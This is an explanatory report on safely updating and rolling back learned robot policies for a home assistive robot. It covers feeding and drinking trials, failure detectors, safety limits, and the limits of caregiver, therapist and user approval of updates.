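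Existing software can run some of the start-up checks. *Nautilus* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that connects policies to simulators and robots. Before a run, the tool compares what the policy expects with what the simulator or robot supplies, sends a few test messages, and blocks the run if, for example, the camera input names or the number of joint commands don't match. These checks wouldn't catch the wrist that turns 20 degrees instead of 5, because the command has the right form and only the scale is wrong. ROBO-COP recalculates its action statistics for every training set. If a home robot did the same, it would need to load the matching statistics every time the orchestrator switched versions.

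A VLA tested in empty air may move unpredictably if it is asked to fetch a cup that isn't there. The software can instead move the arm slowly to a position from an old recording, give the candidate policy the camera images from that moment, let it carry out one short chunk of motion, and stop. This tests whether the motors follow the commands at the right scale and speed, but not whether the policy can do the task.

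Low speed makes the later steps safer but less realistic. With Xiao and Cossovich's voice stop, an arm moving at 5 centimeters per second travels about a centimeter after the command. But the candidate policy learned from recordings at normal speed, and may react differently when the arm lags behind the motion in those recordings. A skill that passes at low speed has to pass again at each higher speed, first on the dummy and then with the user.

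The user can control the contact during the first drink. The arm stops with a straw slightly to one side of her mouth, and she turns her head to reach it. The spoon, wipe and scratch tasks come last because the robot has to make the contact itself.

ROBO-COP's fallback works for the lamp because the incumbent can try again after the candidate misses the switch. During feeding, it would act too late, after the spoon had already hit a tooth. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an older design, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers and updating running systems. It pairs an untrusted controller with a simple safe one, and a monitor switches to the safe one when it detects danger. Near the user's face, such a monitor could check every planned motion before the arm makes it, and check force and distance continuously.

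The incumbent would be a poor choice for the safe controller because it is also a learned policy, and it would have to take over from a position it may never have encountered. Stopping isn't always enough, because the spoon could be left in her mouth. A fixed retreat would probably be better, with the robot withdrawing the spoon slowly along the path it took in, under a low force limit.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends setting a limit on the number of trials and a way to stop them before the robot accepts any update, because restoring the old version can't repair a crushed object. It also recommends keeping the emergency stop, the workspace limits and the authority to promote a policy in a separate service that the training software can't change. In the invented home, the program that trained the candidate therefore couldn't advance it to the next step.

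Each decision also needs a record. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a release ticket that recommends deploying, holding, rolling back or collecting more data, and lists the evidence, the risks that block release, the gaps in testing and the approvals required. The software writes the ticket, but an operator has to confirm the switch.

Some changes in the home should send a skill back to an earlier stage, much as certain changes to a driverless car in California require more test miles. A new spoon, a different headrest or a new version of the orchestrator can make earlier results out of date. The household should agree on a list of such changes beforehand, because on a busy morning a new headrest will not seem like a reason to stop using the robot for breakfast.

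The candidate could take over the tall cup after a week of shadow running, a week of trials and three days near the user, or about two and a half weeks in total. The contact skills would take at least 12 more days, but the household may not need the candidate for those. In ROBO-COP, the orchestrator can choose a policy version each time it calls the VLA, so the home robot could use the candidate for the tall cup and the incumbent for everything else. The incumbent would then still operate the lamp, even if the update has damaged the candidate's lamp skill. The full set of trials would be needed only for drinking and for any sequence in which one version must continue from where the other stopped.

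The robot would have to store both versions and either keep both in memory or pause to load one. After several updates, it might be running four or five versions, each with its own statistics and notes. Eventually the manufacturer would want to merge them by retraining a single policy on all the recordings, and that policy would have to go through every step of the process.

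## How is a bad update noticed and undone?

A robot that has kept its complete old version can switch back in seconds, but noticing that it should switch takes much longer. Under a reasonable trigger rule, a feeding skill that has begun to fail one time in five would stay in service for about half a day, and an equally damaged blanket skill for four weeks. Until then, the safety layer and whoever is in the room must protect the user.

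### What has to come back with the weights

Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the robot's policy and everything that version depended on. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists what a robot release should bundle with the weights, including image preprocessing, the conversion of the policy's outputs into motions, controller settings, firmware and calibration. Changing any one of these can invalidate earlier test results.

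Suppose the manufacturer restores only the weights and leaves the cup update's action statistics in place, so that an output of 1 still turns the wrist to 10 degrees instead of the old 40. The old policy has to turn the wrist to 30 degrees to keep a full spoon level, so it outputs 0.75. The robot converts that to 7.5 degrees, and the spoon arrives tilted by 22.5 degrees, spilling food that the old policy never used to spill.

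Notes about the new policy can also mislead the orchestrator, so Zhang and colleagues revise them after rejecting an update. After the software in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* restored an old skill, it could still have the removed version's score recorded as the skill's best, so it might measure later retraining against the wrong standard.

Some parts of the system should stay as they are when a bad update is undone. For example, if a technician recalibrated the camera last week, the old calibration no longer matches the camera's position.

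| Part of the version | What to do on rollback | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, action statistics and image preprocessing | Restore together | The wrist turns 7.5 degrees instead of 30 |
| Prompts | Restore | The old policy receives wording it never trained on |
| Orchestrator's notes | Restore, and mark anything learned since as unverified | The robot relies on a skill the old version lacks |
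| Failure detector and its thresholds | Restore | The alarms fit a different policy |
| Camera calibration | Keep the current one and check it | The spoon arrives off-center |
| Safety settings | Keep the current ones | A force limit lowered after a sore lip goes back up |
| Training-data record | Keep for both versions | Nobody can find the recordings that caused the fault |
| Test results | Keep, with dates | The household trusts tests that predate her new headrest |

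*RoboLineage* describes software that freezes the list of training recordings before training starts, then links each policy to that list, the policy it came from and the version of the training code. If three hurried corrections are found to have caused the fault, an engineer can remove them and retrain the policy.

### How the switch works

Like many phones, a home robot can install updates using two storage slots. While the current version runs from slot A, the robot downloads the new one into slot B. It then checks the new version's digital signature, a code that only the manufacturer's private key can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the file. If the signature is valid, the robot restarts from slot B on a trial basis.

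At startup, the robot tests itself by loading every file, running the policy on a few saved images with fixed random noise, and comparing the resulting joint commands, in degrees, with those the manufacturer recorded. This catches a missing or mismatched statistics file. If the test passes, the robot marks slot B as good. If the test fails or the robot crashes, a counter of failed starts goes up. After a set number of failures, such as three, a small startup program separate from both versions returns the robot to slot A.

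Signatures can also interfere with rollback. An attacker could reinstall a correctly signed old version that has a known security hole, so many devices refuse anything older than what they already run. The manufacturer therefore has to number security fixes separately from policies, which lets the robot return to last month's policy while keeping its current network software.

The robot must also be able to return to its previous policy without a network connection. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026) describes how Agility Robotics delivers software, configurations, models and calibrations to its warehouse robots over the air, and treats unreliable Wi-Fi as normal. If a home robot's policy runs on a remote server, the old version has to stay available there, and the robot has no policy at all if it loses its connection.

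These checks don't detect a policy that runs without errors but behaves badly. A candidate policy that pushes the spoon a centimeter too deep has a valid signature, starts the first time and produces its plans on time. It also passes the self-test, because the manufacturer recorded the test's expected commands from that same policy.

### Watching for failures as they happen

A runtime failure detector monitors each attempt and raises an alarm if the robot seems to be failing. The usual measures, set out in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), are the share of failed attempts that trigger an alarm at any point, the share of successful attempts that trigger a false alarm, and how early the first alarm comes.

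*SAFE* (2025) detects failures from the VLA's internal activity, which tends to be similar in failed attempts across tasks. A small network turns that activity into a failure score in under a millisecond. On simulated tasks outside the detector's training data, a failed attempt scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time. *SAFE* uses successful attempts to set an alarm threshold that varies over the course of an attempt, so that a new success should stay below it with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. In the paper's real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped, which would be too late to prevent a cup of tea from spilling.

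*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that is trained on only 10 to 50 successful attempts per task, so a household would not have to stage failures. FIPER raises an alarm when both the camera images look unfamiliar and repeated samples of the policy's next motion vary widely. Across three simulated and two real tasks, it caught 91% of failures, on average about 30% of the way through the time allowed, but it also raised alarms in 35% of successful attempts. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16% and detection to 72%. When either sign alone was enough for an alarm, the detector caught every failure but also raised alarms in 95% of successful attempts.

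*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) scores a motion before the arm makes it. One network rates the current camera images, and another predicts, in compressed form, what the cameras would show after the proposed motion. On three real tasks with fine-tuned π0.5 policies (folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes), its balanced accuracy averaged 80%, compared with 69% for FIPER and 75% for a detector from *SAFE* on the same recordings. The prediction adds about 14 milliseconds to each plan, so it could run in a home, but *ReAP* needs failed attempts for training. The researchers only logged the alarms, so the experiment doesn't show whether stopping the arm would have prevented the failures. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks relationships between objects, such as gripper and cup, without access to the policy's internals. It reached 73% on three real tasks, compared with 65% for the best alternative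 tested.

A failure detector that works well in simulation can do much worse on a real robot. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, split a policy's internal activity into features with names such as "gripper closing next", so that an alarm comes with a possible reason. In simulation, their detector caught 99% of π0.5's failures. On a real arm with a fine-tuned π0.5, the main versions of the detector were not clearly better than chance. When the task was to put a pot and its lid on a stove, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successes. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The results were weak partly because the operator stopped the arm quickly, which left little of each failure on record. The automatic explanation named the right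 failure in only 3 of the 8 cases that the researchers could check.

In a home, most attempts succeed, so most alarms would be false. If the robot is used 100 times a day and fails 5 times, then at FIPER's rates, about 5 alarms would be correct and 33 false. Such an alarm is a reason to pause the arm, but not to withdraw an update.

The update can also make the detector less reliable, because retraining changes the policy's internal activity while the detector's thresholds come from the old policy's successes. *SAFECAST* (2026) describes how to train and calibrate detectors to work better under changed conditions, but the manufacturer would still have to refit the detector for each candidate, perhaps using that candidate's successful trials on the dummy. These detectors are also trained on task outcomes, so they may miss a spoon that goes in too deep but delivers the food.

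### How many failures should send a skill back?

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* tested a simple rollback trigger in simulation. The researchers damaged 12 updates by adding noise to the weights, then installed them. Software restored the previous version whenever the average reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of the 12 and never rolled back without cause. All three misses came in one of the four runs, where each drop stayed within the 15% tolerance. Testing before installation rejected all 12, but the damage was so heavy that this was almost certain. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates.

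Each of those rounds had 30 attempts, but a home robot needs a rule it can apply after each use. Suppose every skill normally succeeds 95% of the time, and the robot restores the old version of a skill at that skill's fourth failure within a block of 20 uses.

A skill that is as good as before has a 1.6% chance of reaching four failures in a block. With ten such skills, the chance that at least one is rolled back during its first block is 1 − 0.984¹⁰, or about 15%. If the update has cut a skill's success rate to 80%, each block has a 59% chance of reaching four failures, and the skill stays in service for 28 uses on average. At a 50% success rate, the average is about eight uses. How many days this takes depends on how often she uses the skill.

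| Skill | Uses per day | Time in service at 80% success | Time in service at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding with a spoon | 60 bites | Half a day | Part of one meal |
| Handing her a drink | 5 | 5 to 6 days | 1 to 2 days |
| Pulling up a blanket | 1 | 4 weeks | 8 days |

The same rule can't run forever, because a good feeding skill goes through three blocks a day and would be withdrawn within a month 76% of the time. After the first few days, the robot could judge feeding by the day and withdraw the skill once nine of the day's 60 bites have failed. That would withdraw a good skill in about 8% of months and still catch a fall to 80% success on 87% of days.

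The count's accuracy depends on how well the robot checks its own success. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines simulated attempts that passed such a check although the task had failed. Joint readings could help expose these failures, but only through speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which are too small for a real robot's sensors to detect. If the check missed half the failures, the rule would catch the 80% skill in only 13% of blocks, and the skill would remain on the robot for about 146 uses instead of 28. The robot should therefore also count a failure whenever the caregiver takes over or the user immediately repeats a request.

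A single harmful event, such as a contact above the force limit, a touch near the eye or a spilled hot drink, should be enough to roll back the skill.

A robot may fail more often after an update because something in the home or the hardware has changed, rather than because the update is bad. In *LIBERO-MAX*, a change partway through a simulated task broke between 21% and 56% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, depending on the policy. A moved lamp or a loose camera could hurt both the old policy and the updated one. After a rollback, the robot should run both policies from the same layouts, with the dummy in the user's place. If the old policy also fails, someone should look for the cause in the home or the hardware.

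### The limits that no update may change

The safety layer should run on its own controller with its own memory, so that neither an update nor a rollback can alter it. It can guarantee limits only on quantities that it measures and controls, such as speed, force and arm position.

The force limit protects her teeth only if the speed limit is low, because the arm keeps moving for a moment after contact before it stops. The extra force is roughly k·v·t, where k is the stiffness of whatever the spoon touches, v is the speed and t is the delay. At 5 centimeters per second and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the spoon travels another half a millimeter. If the stiffness is 1 newton per millimeter for her lips and 50 for a tooth, the extra force is half a newton on her lips and 25 newtons on the tooth. At 25 centimeters per second, it would be 125 newtons on the tooth.

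Limits are also easy to get wrong. The safety layer in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* removed at least 98% of violations on five of six simulated tasks, mostly by stopping the robot from moving. A forbidden zone was in the middle of the workspace, so the layer canceled between 75% and 100% of all actions, and no task succeeded. Its "force limit" was actually a second speed limit that didn't use measured force. On a two-armed task, the layer monitored only one arm. An installer should check that the layer receives the arm's true position and contact force, and that it allows a known good feeding motion.

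Feeding requires an exception to the workspace limit, because the spoon has to enter any forbidden zone around the user's face that would protect her eyes. The layer can leave a narrow corridor open to her mouth, but this depends on a camera locating her mouth correctly.

Limits on force, speed and workspace would not stop the robot from spilling a hot drink on its user. The arm could lift a cup of tea gently, carry it slowly over her lap and tilt it 10 centimeters short of her lips, pouring tea onto her legs without exceeding any of those limits. Limiting the cup's tilt when it is away from her mouth would prevent that spill, but not one from a cup that slides out of a weak grip. Letting drinks cool before the robot handles them prevents scalds whatever the policy does.

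### Getting to a safe state first

Stopping ends the arm's motion as fast as possible, often by locking the brakes. Holding still keeps the motors powered so the arm can keep supporting a full cup. Retreating moves the arm away from the user along a fixed path. Reverting changes only the software, so it can't remove a spoon from the user's mouth.

*Physical AI* recommends that a robot secure its load and reach a tested stopping state before anyone restores the old version. If the fault appears while the spoon is in the user's mouth, the arm should first hold still, but loosely enough to give way if she turns her head. Locked brakes would hold the spoon rigidly between her teeth. The arm can then make its slow, fixed retreat and park.

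The robot should load the old policy only then. Even that may not restore safe operation, as Qin and colleagues found in simulation. The robot should also check the scene before acting, instead of resuming the interrupted task. The record may not show whether the user got the last bite, and repeating the command could bring another spoonful while she is still chewing.

A stopped robot can also be a hazard, for example if the user is cold at three in the morning and can't reach her blanket. Bogle and Corpuz rank quick repair above preventing failures, which makes sense for operating her lamp but not for feeding her with a spoon. The robot should revert to an earlier version one skill at a time, so that a fault in handling cups doesn't also stop it from fetching the blanket. Her way of calling for help should not depend on the policy. *Physical AI* recommends a physical test before a restored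 robot returns to service, but nobody can supervise one at that hour. The caregiver could instead run a few daytime trials of the old version each week, so that it is ready if the robot needs it at night. New versions should take over in the morning, so that there is time to notice problems during the day.

The old version may no longer suit the home or the user. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* points out that a restored skill depends on surroundings that may have changed since its training. The family may have thrown away the old cups, or the user may sit lower and have less control of her neck than three months ago. For feeding, the old policy could then be more dangerous than the faulty new one. The household's list of changes that call for new tests should apply to the old version too, and include changes in her body. If no version passes, the robot should leave the task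 to a person.

Some problems are never logged because the user can't report them. She can't speak with a spoon in her mouth and may not feel a blanket dragging on her leg. Another user might not speak at all. After each meal, the robot can ask whether anything hurt, let her answer with a switch, and record silence as "unknown" instead of "fine". The caregiver can check her lips, gums and skin every day during the first week.

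Force readings can reveal a change before the user is sore. Suppose the old policy pressed on her lips with an average of 1 newton, varying by about half a newton from bite to bite, and the new one averages 1.5 newtons. About seven bites would usually be enough to detect the difference, even if every bite counted as a success.

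## Can a therapist, a caregiver or the user meaningfully approve an update?

An occupational therapist can judge whether the user will be able to drink safely from a tall cup, and the user can decide whether she wants the robot to bring it to her. Neither can tell from watching a few drinks whether the new policy will hurt her once in 200 drinks. Their approval is meaningful if the approval form asks each of them only about things they can observe or decide, and the manufacturer is responsible for everything else.

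### Five conditions for a real approval

An approver needs enough time to decide and evidence about the particular skill they are approving. That evidence must let them predict what the robot will do in situations they haven't watched. They must also be able to refuse the update and still have a working robot the next morning. Everyone should know beforehand who is responsible for what, because otherwise the last person to sign may be blamed for a fault they had no way of finding.

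| Condition | Therapist | Caregiver | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | Watches a few uses per visit | Watches most uses and notices spills and sore skin | Feels contact, except where she has lost sensation |
| Prediction | Knows what her body can do, but not what the policy will do | Knows where the old version fails, but not yet the new one | Knows where the old version fails, but not yet the new one |
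| Time | Perhaps an hour, weeks apart | Minutes, between other care tasks | More, but tests use up her meals and energy |
| Freedom to refuse | Good, if independent of the manufacturer | Weak, if the family or an agency wants the update | Good only if the old version stays in service |
| Responsibility | Clinical advice | Standing by and pressing stop | Her own choice, but not hidden faults |

A household's freedom to refuse an update depends mostly on the manufacturer. If the company stopped sending security fixes to robots running the old policy, a household that refused would gradually lose the use of its robot.

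The caregiver recorded the 40 corrections, so they also have to judge the results of their own teaching. Participants in the experiment by Solomon and colleagues likewise judged a simulated agent they had corrected themselves. They tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though the researchers had told them explicitly that an update could make the agent worse. A therapist who had no part in the corrections may find it easier to reject an update.

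### What a therapist can see, and what stays hidden

When therapists fit a powered wheelchair or a robotic arm, they check how the person sits, how far they can reach or turn their head, how quickly they tire, and which switch, joystick or voice control they can use reliably. For eating and drinking, they also look for signs of unsafe swallowing, such as coughing or a wet-sounding voice after a sip, often with a speech-language pathologist.

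The tall cup's straw may sit higher than the old one, so the user might tip her head back to drink. For someone with a weak swallow, that makes it easier for liquid to enter the airway, yet the robot's software would record a successful drink.

Clinics also measure how much a person needs a robotic arm and what for. In *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, nine German centers for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively weakens the muscles, scored patients' own arm function from 0 to 12. The average was 1.7. Of 85 patients who had not yet received a robotic arm, 88% wanted it for movements close to the body and 86% for drinks. Of 14 who already had one, 71% used it close to the body and 79% for drinks. A therapist can use these measurements of patients to identify which skills an update must not damage, but they don't measure the robot.

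*A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems* describes a broader evaluation that covers dignity, independence and wheelchair fit, as well as collision avoidance and anomaly detection. It is based on observations and interviews with five care recipients and five caregivers, and on a survey of 15 specialists, including occupational therapists. A therapist can assess dignity and fit on a home visit, but would need the manufacturer's data to assess collision avoidance.

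The therapist who tested Jenamani and colleagues' mealtime robot preferred the adapted version to the standard one in all ten scenarios and gave the adaptations the highest scores. The therapist also praised the screen's contrast and the option of speaking instead of typing. These judgments help show whether a robot suits a person, but ten good scenarios can't rule out a rare fault.

A visiting therapist could easily miss a problem. During meals in two homes, the same robot failed to deliver 6 of 76 bites (8%), but two of the five meals with solid food had no failed deliveries. A therapist who visited during one of those two meals would have seen no failures. A therapist who comes to check the cup also has no reason to ask the robot to operate the blinds, and so wouldn't notice if it had lost that skill.

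### Can people predict a policy from what they are shown?

In 2018, two groups of researchers proposed showing people the moments that matter most, instead of an ordinary stretch of behavior. According to *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Amir and Amir selected situations in which a wrong action could greatly reduce the agent's future reward. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, selected situations s where

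max Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a) > t.

Q(s,a) is the robot's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s, the maximum and the average run over all possible actions, and t is a threshold. The difference between the maximum and the average estimates how much reward the robot would lose by acting at random instead of taking the best action. It would be small when the robot holds a spoon in open space and large when the spoon is between someone's teeth.

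Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to errors in such displays, using 72 online participants in six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states from the video game Pong, and the sixth was told only that the policy won 95% of its games. Trust fell clearly when a policy made a visibly wrong move. It did not fall significantly when the set left out an important situation, a sign that the policy had not learned to treat that situation as important. People are evidently better at noticing a wrong action than a missing situation, so a caregiver may not notice that a robot has forgotten a skill.

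In the second experiment, 60 people judged two simulated driving policies. One crashed about once every 700 time steps. The other crashed about once every 640 and also failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants saw either ten critical states from each policy, a minute of driving, or randomly chosen situations. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more likely to say they would take control from the worse policy than from the better one. But they were also less willing than the other participants to take control from either policy, so seeing critical states increased trust in the worse policy as well. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method places a heavy burden on the user.

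It also doesn't transfer directly to the robot in the invented home, because a VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations has no estimate of future reward, which is needed to calculate critical states. The manufacturer could instead show the moments during shadow running when the old and new versions disagreed most. This resembles the most successful display in Solomon and colleagues' experiment, but as with any shadow log, a large disagreement may be the improvement the family wanted.

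Later studies asked people to predict behavior they had not seen. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants studied a short summary of an agent's choices, then predicted its actions in situations outside the summary. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), people learned the behavior of two simulated robots, including a taxi on a grid of just 12 squares. Earlier work had found a limit to how well people learn subtle policies from demonstrations, even with tests and feedback. Narayan found that people remembered a policy better over time if they had also seen wrong demonstrations and explained their reasoning aloud. The people who predicted best worked out the robot's priorities, such as how far it would go to avoid mud. A VLA trained to imitate recordings has no such list of priorities for people to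 work out.

Demonstrating each skill separately can also mislead. According to *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a study of teams of robots, showing each robot's most likely sequence of tasks separately may misrepresent what the robots do together. The invented home could have a similar problem if the old version opens the fridge and the new one takes out the tall cup, because a good demonstration of each skill would not show the switch between versions.

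Numbers help people less than one might expect. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and showed the rest 16 household tasks from published robot tests. Before each video, participants saw some combination of the robot's success rate on the task, its likely failure, and the same information for a similar task. Only the success rate on the task itself significantly improved their predictions, and even then they were right just 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who predicted success every time would have done slightly better. (The researchers counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, which probably lowered the score.)

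When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its stated success rate averaged only about 76%. A caregiver might feel just as confident about a robot that drops about one cup in four. Many participants also asked for more information about failures, and two of the 14 people who watched a real robot in a follow-up study asked what it might damage or whom it might hurt.

People review an update much better when someone can write down exactly what it changed. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), 41 people reviewed changes to written rules about who may access computer data. With an exact summary of the rules' effects, 39 answered the first review question correctly and 38 the second, and the average time fell from 186 seconds to 106. A similar summary helped one user in the home study by Jenamani and colleagues. She asked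 the robot to use a button to signal the end of a sip, and its language model applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper too. The robot reported what it had changed, so she could ask follow-up questions and, after several attempts, get the settings she wanted.

The manufacturer can specify which tasks the retrained weights may control and enforce that limit in software, even though no exact summary exists for billions of weights. A caregiver can understand and approve a rule such as "The new version will handle only the tall cup."

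### What happens when the recommendation is wrong

A test report that recommends installing an update is advice from a machine, or at least from a company that knows far more about the machine than the reader does. Experiments show that clinicians can find such advice hard to reject, even on a subject they know well. Psychologists call the tendency to accept it automation bias.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A household that has approved ten good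 updates in a row would trust the next one much as these radiologists trusted the AI after their first ten mammograms.

Explanations did little to help in the largest of these trials. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians made 73.0% of the diagnoses correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice included an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used, the drop was 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that diagnosed pneumonia from the patient's age. The image highlighted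 bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia, but some clinicians accepted the diagnosis.

Training doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians offered suggestions with planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 points lower than those offered error-free suggestions.

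Explanations are sometimes useful. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations made clinicians think longer when they disagreed with a model, which may reduce overreliance, but it also cites evidence that explanations can create false confidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but the improvement was not significant.

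These experiments may exaggerate the danger in daily practice, because researchers planted errors far more often than a good product would make them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, physicians who used a chatbot's assessments wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't, with no sign of copying. However, the trial did not test whether physicians would catch a serious error, and an approver's signature is useful only if the approver would catch one.

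Someone approving an update at home is probably in a worse position than the clinicians, because a caregiver can't examine the policy the way a radiologist can look at a mammogram again. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check.

### Does a signature catch errors or just move the blame?

Critics of human oversight argue that sign-off fails to catch errors and also does harm. A manufacturer that expects a caregiver to catch bad updates may test less itself. If the robot then injures the user, the caregiver may be blamed for signing the approval form, even though the fault was in weights that nobody in the home could inspect. The experiments above support the claim that approvers miss errors, but they didn't measure who gets blamed afterward.

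Defenders reply that people in the home notice things that engineers don't. The home trial by Nanavati and colleagues has two examples, neither of which a manufacturer's laboratory tests would have covered. Ko, the user, realized that reflections on his forehead were confusing the face detector and had a caregiver put a cap on his head. Another caregiver saw the robot pick up carrots but not zucchini, concluded that the zucchini was too soft or too small, and thought that after a few more meals she could prepare food to suit the robot.

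However, people could see both problems, try a remedy and check whether it worked. If the robot pushes a spoon too deep once in 200 bites, they have nothing to observe until it happens. Local knowledge is therefore a good reason to involve the household in an approval, but not to let its approval replace tests.

One response is to ask approvers only questions they are competent to answer. This should help, since people defer less when they can check an answer for themselves. But the radiologists were answering a narrow question well within their training, and a wrong suggestion still misled most of them. Before seeing the manufacturer's recommendation, the therapist should therefore also record whether the user can drink comfortably from the tall cup. The caregiver and therapist can test this together, with the caregiver holding the cup where the robot stopped in front of the dummy, so that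 they can spot a bad straw position before the robot comes near the user.

When people in the home are asked only narrow questions, none of them answers the hardest one, which is how often the policy will do something dangerous. The manufacturer has to answer that question with test results and take responsibility for them.

A manufacturer could also test whether caregivers' approvals are informative by showing each caregiver ten pairs of demonstrations on the dummy. The new version would be better in five pairs, and engineers would have deliberately made it worse in the other five. Someone guessing would judge at least nine pairs correctly only about 1% of the time. If most caregivers did no better than guessing, the manufacturer should drop that question from the form, because a signature would only give false reassurance.

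### The user's own decision

The user is the person the robot might hurt, so her consent is different from a caregiver's approval of a test result. She may reasonably accept a risk that a caregiver would refuse on her behalf. Suppose she is alone for three hours each afternoon, and the old policy can't handle her tall cup, while the updated one can but occasionally spills. She might prefer an occasional spill of cool water to three hours without a drink. A caregiver who would have to explain the wet clothes might reject the update.

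Disabled people disagree about which tasks robots should be allowed to help with. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, some participants would try the arm first when they were alone, but might leave urgent tasks to a caregiver. Participants generally thought the arm unsuitable for personal care and close physical contact, whereas 88% of the ALS patients in Germany wanted it for movements close to the body. The ALS patients had very little arm function left, which may explain part of the difference, but nobody can infer this user's preference from a survey.

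The home studies found that users care a great deal about control, including over changes to the robot. Another co-author of the study by Nanavati and colleagues, who also had quadriplegia and died before the home trial, had long let only his mother feed him. He hoped that with a robot "it would be me feeding me". Ko adjusted the arm's positions before every meal and tested the resulting motions until he was satisfied. He called this level of control "the sweet spot", but wanted the software to handle the map of obstacles around him automatically. In interviews by Jenamani and colleagues, one person said that pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen would feel like losing control.

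Ko's example also shows that a user can want control without accepting more risk. When he didn't trust the face detector, he steered the fork to his mouth himself. He found a starting position from which moving a single joint would bring it there, so he needed only one button. An approval form that offers only "accept" and "reject" wouldn't let a user propose a solution like that. The user in the invented home can't steer a joystick, but she could ask for the new version to stop farther away, work only in daylight or handle only cold drinks.

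The user needs to know how the risk would affect her day. If the new version tips the tall cup in 3 of 150 dry runs, the true rate could still be about 5%, which at five drinks a day means almost two tipped cups a week. She can weigh that more easily than "98% success", especially with a note on the approval form that the drink will be cool and the caregiver will be there.

Users with little speech need a reliable way to say no. They could answer with a switch or eye movements, but a muscle spasm can also press a switch. The caregiver can ask the question both ways, "Do you want to try the new version?" and "Do you want to keep the old one?", and treat conflicting answers or silence as a no for that day. The therapist should ask at least once without the caregiver or the manufacturer in the room, because the user depends on both and may find it hard to disappoint them.

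The user's consent doesn't make a fault less likely, and it doesn't cover the risk to a caregiver working next to the arm. The caregiver can refuse to stand there, which stops the trial from going ahead, but that is different from making the user's decision for her.

### An approval form for the new cup

The example form below and its test results are invented. The new version has passed its dry runs and is about to bring its first drink to the user.

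| Line on the form | Who answers | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She can reach the straw without tipping her head back, and swallows safely." | Therapist, using a hand-held cup | The cup and straw position suit her body that day | Where the robot will actually stop, or how she will drink when tired |
| "I tried the stop button today and it worked." | Caregiver | The button works and the caregiver can use it | Whether the caregiver will react in time |
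| "The new version handles only the tall cup. The current version does everything else." | Manufacturer | Which tasks the new weights can affect, if software enforces the rule | Whether the robot switches smoothly between versions |
| "In 150 dry runs each, the current version tipped the tall cup 45 times and the new version 3 times." | Manufacturer | The new grip is much better with an empty cup | How it holds a full, heavier cup |
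| "The highest force on the dummy's lips was a fifth of the limit." | Manufacturer | The robot pressed gently in those runs | What happens if she coughs or turns her head |
| "We watched the five motions that differ most between the versions, and none worried us." | Caregiver and user | Nobody objects to the motions in the videos | What the robot does in other situations, or once in 200 drinks |
| "The current version is still installed and passed a test drink on the dummy today." | Caregiver | The household can go back | Whether switching back would prevent an injury in progress |
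| "We answer for faults in the policy. The caregiver answers only for standing by with the stop button." | Manufacturer | What each party has promised | How a court would divide responsibility |
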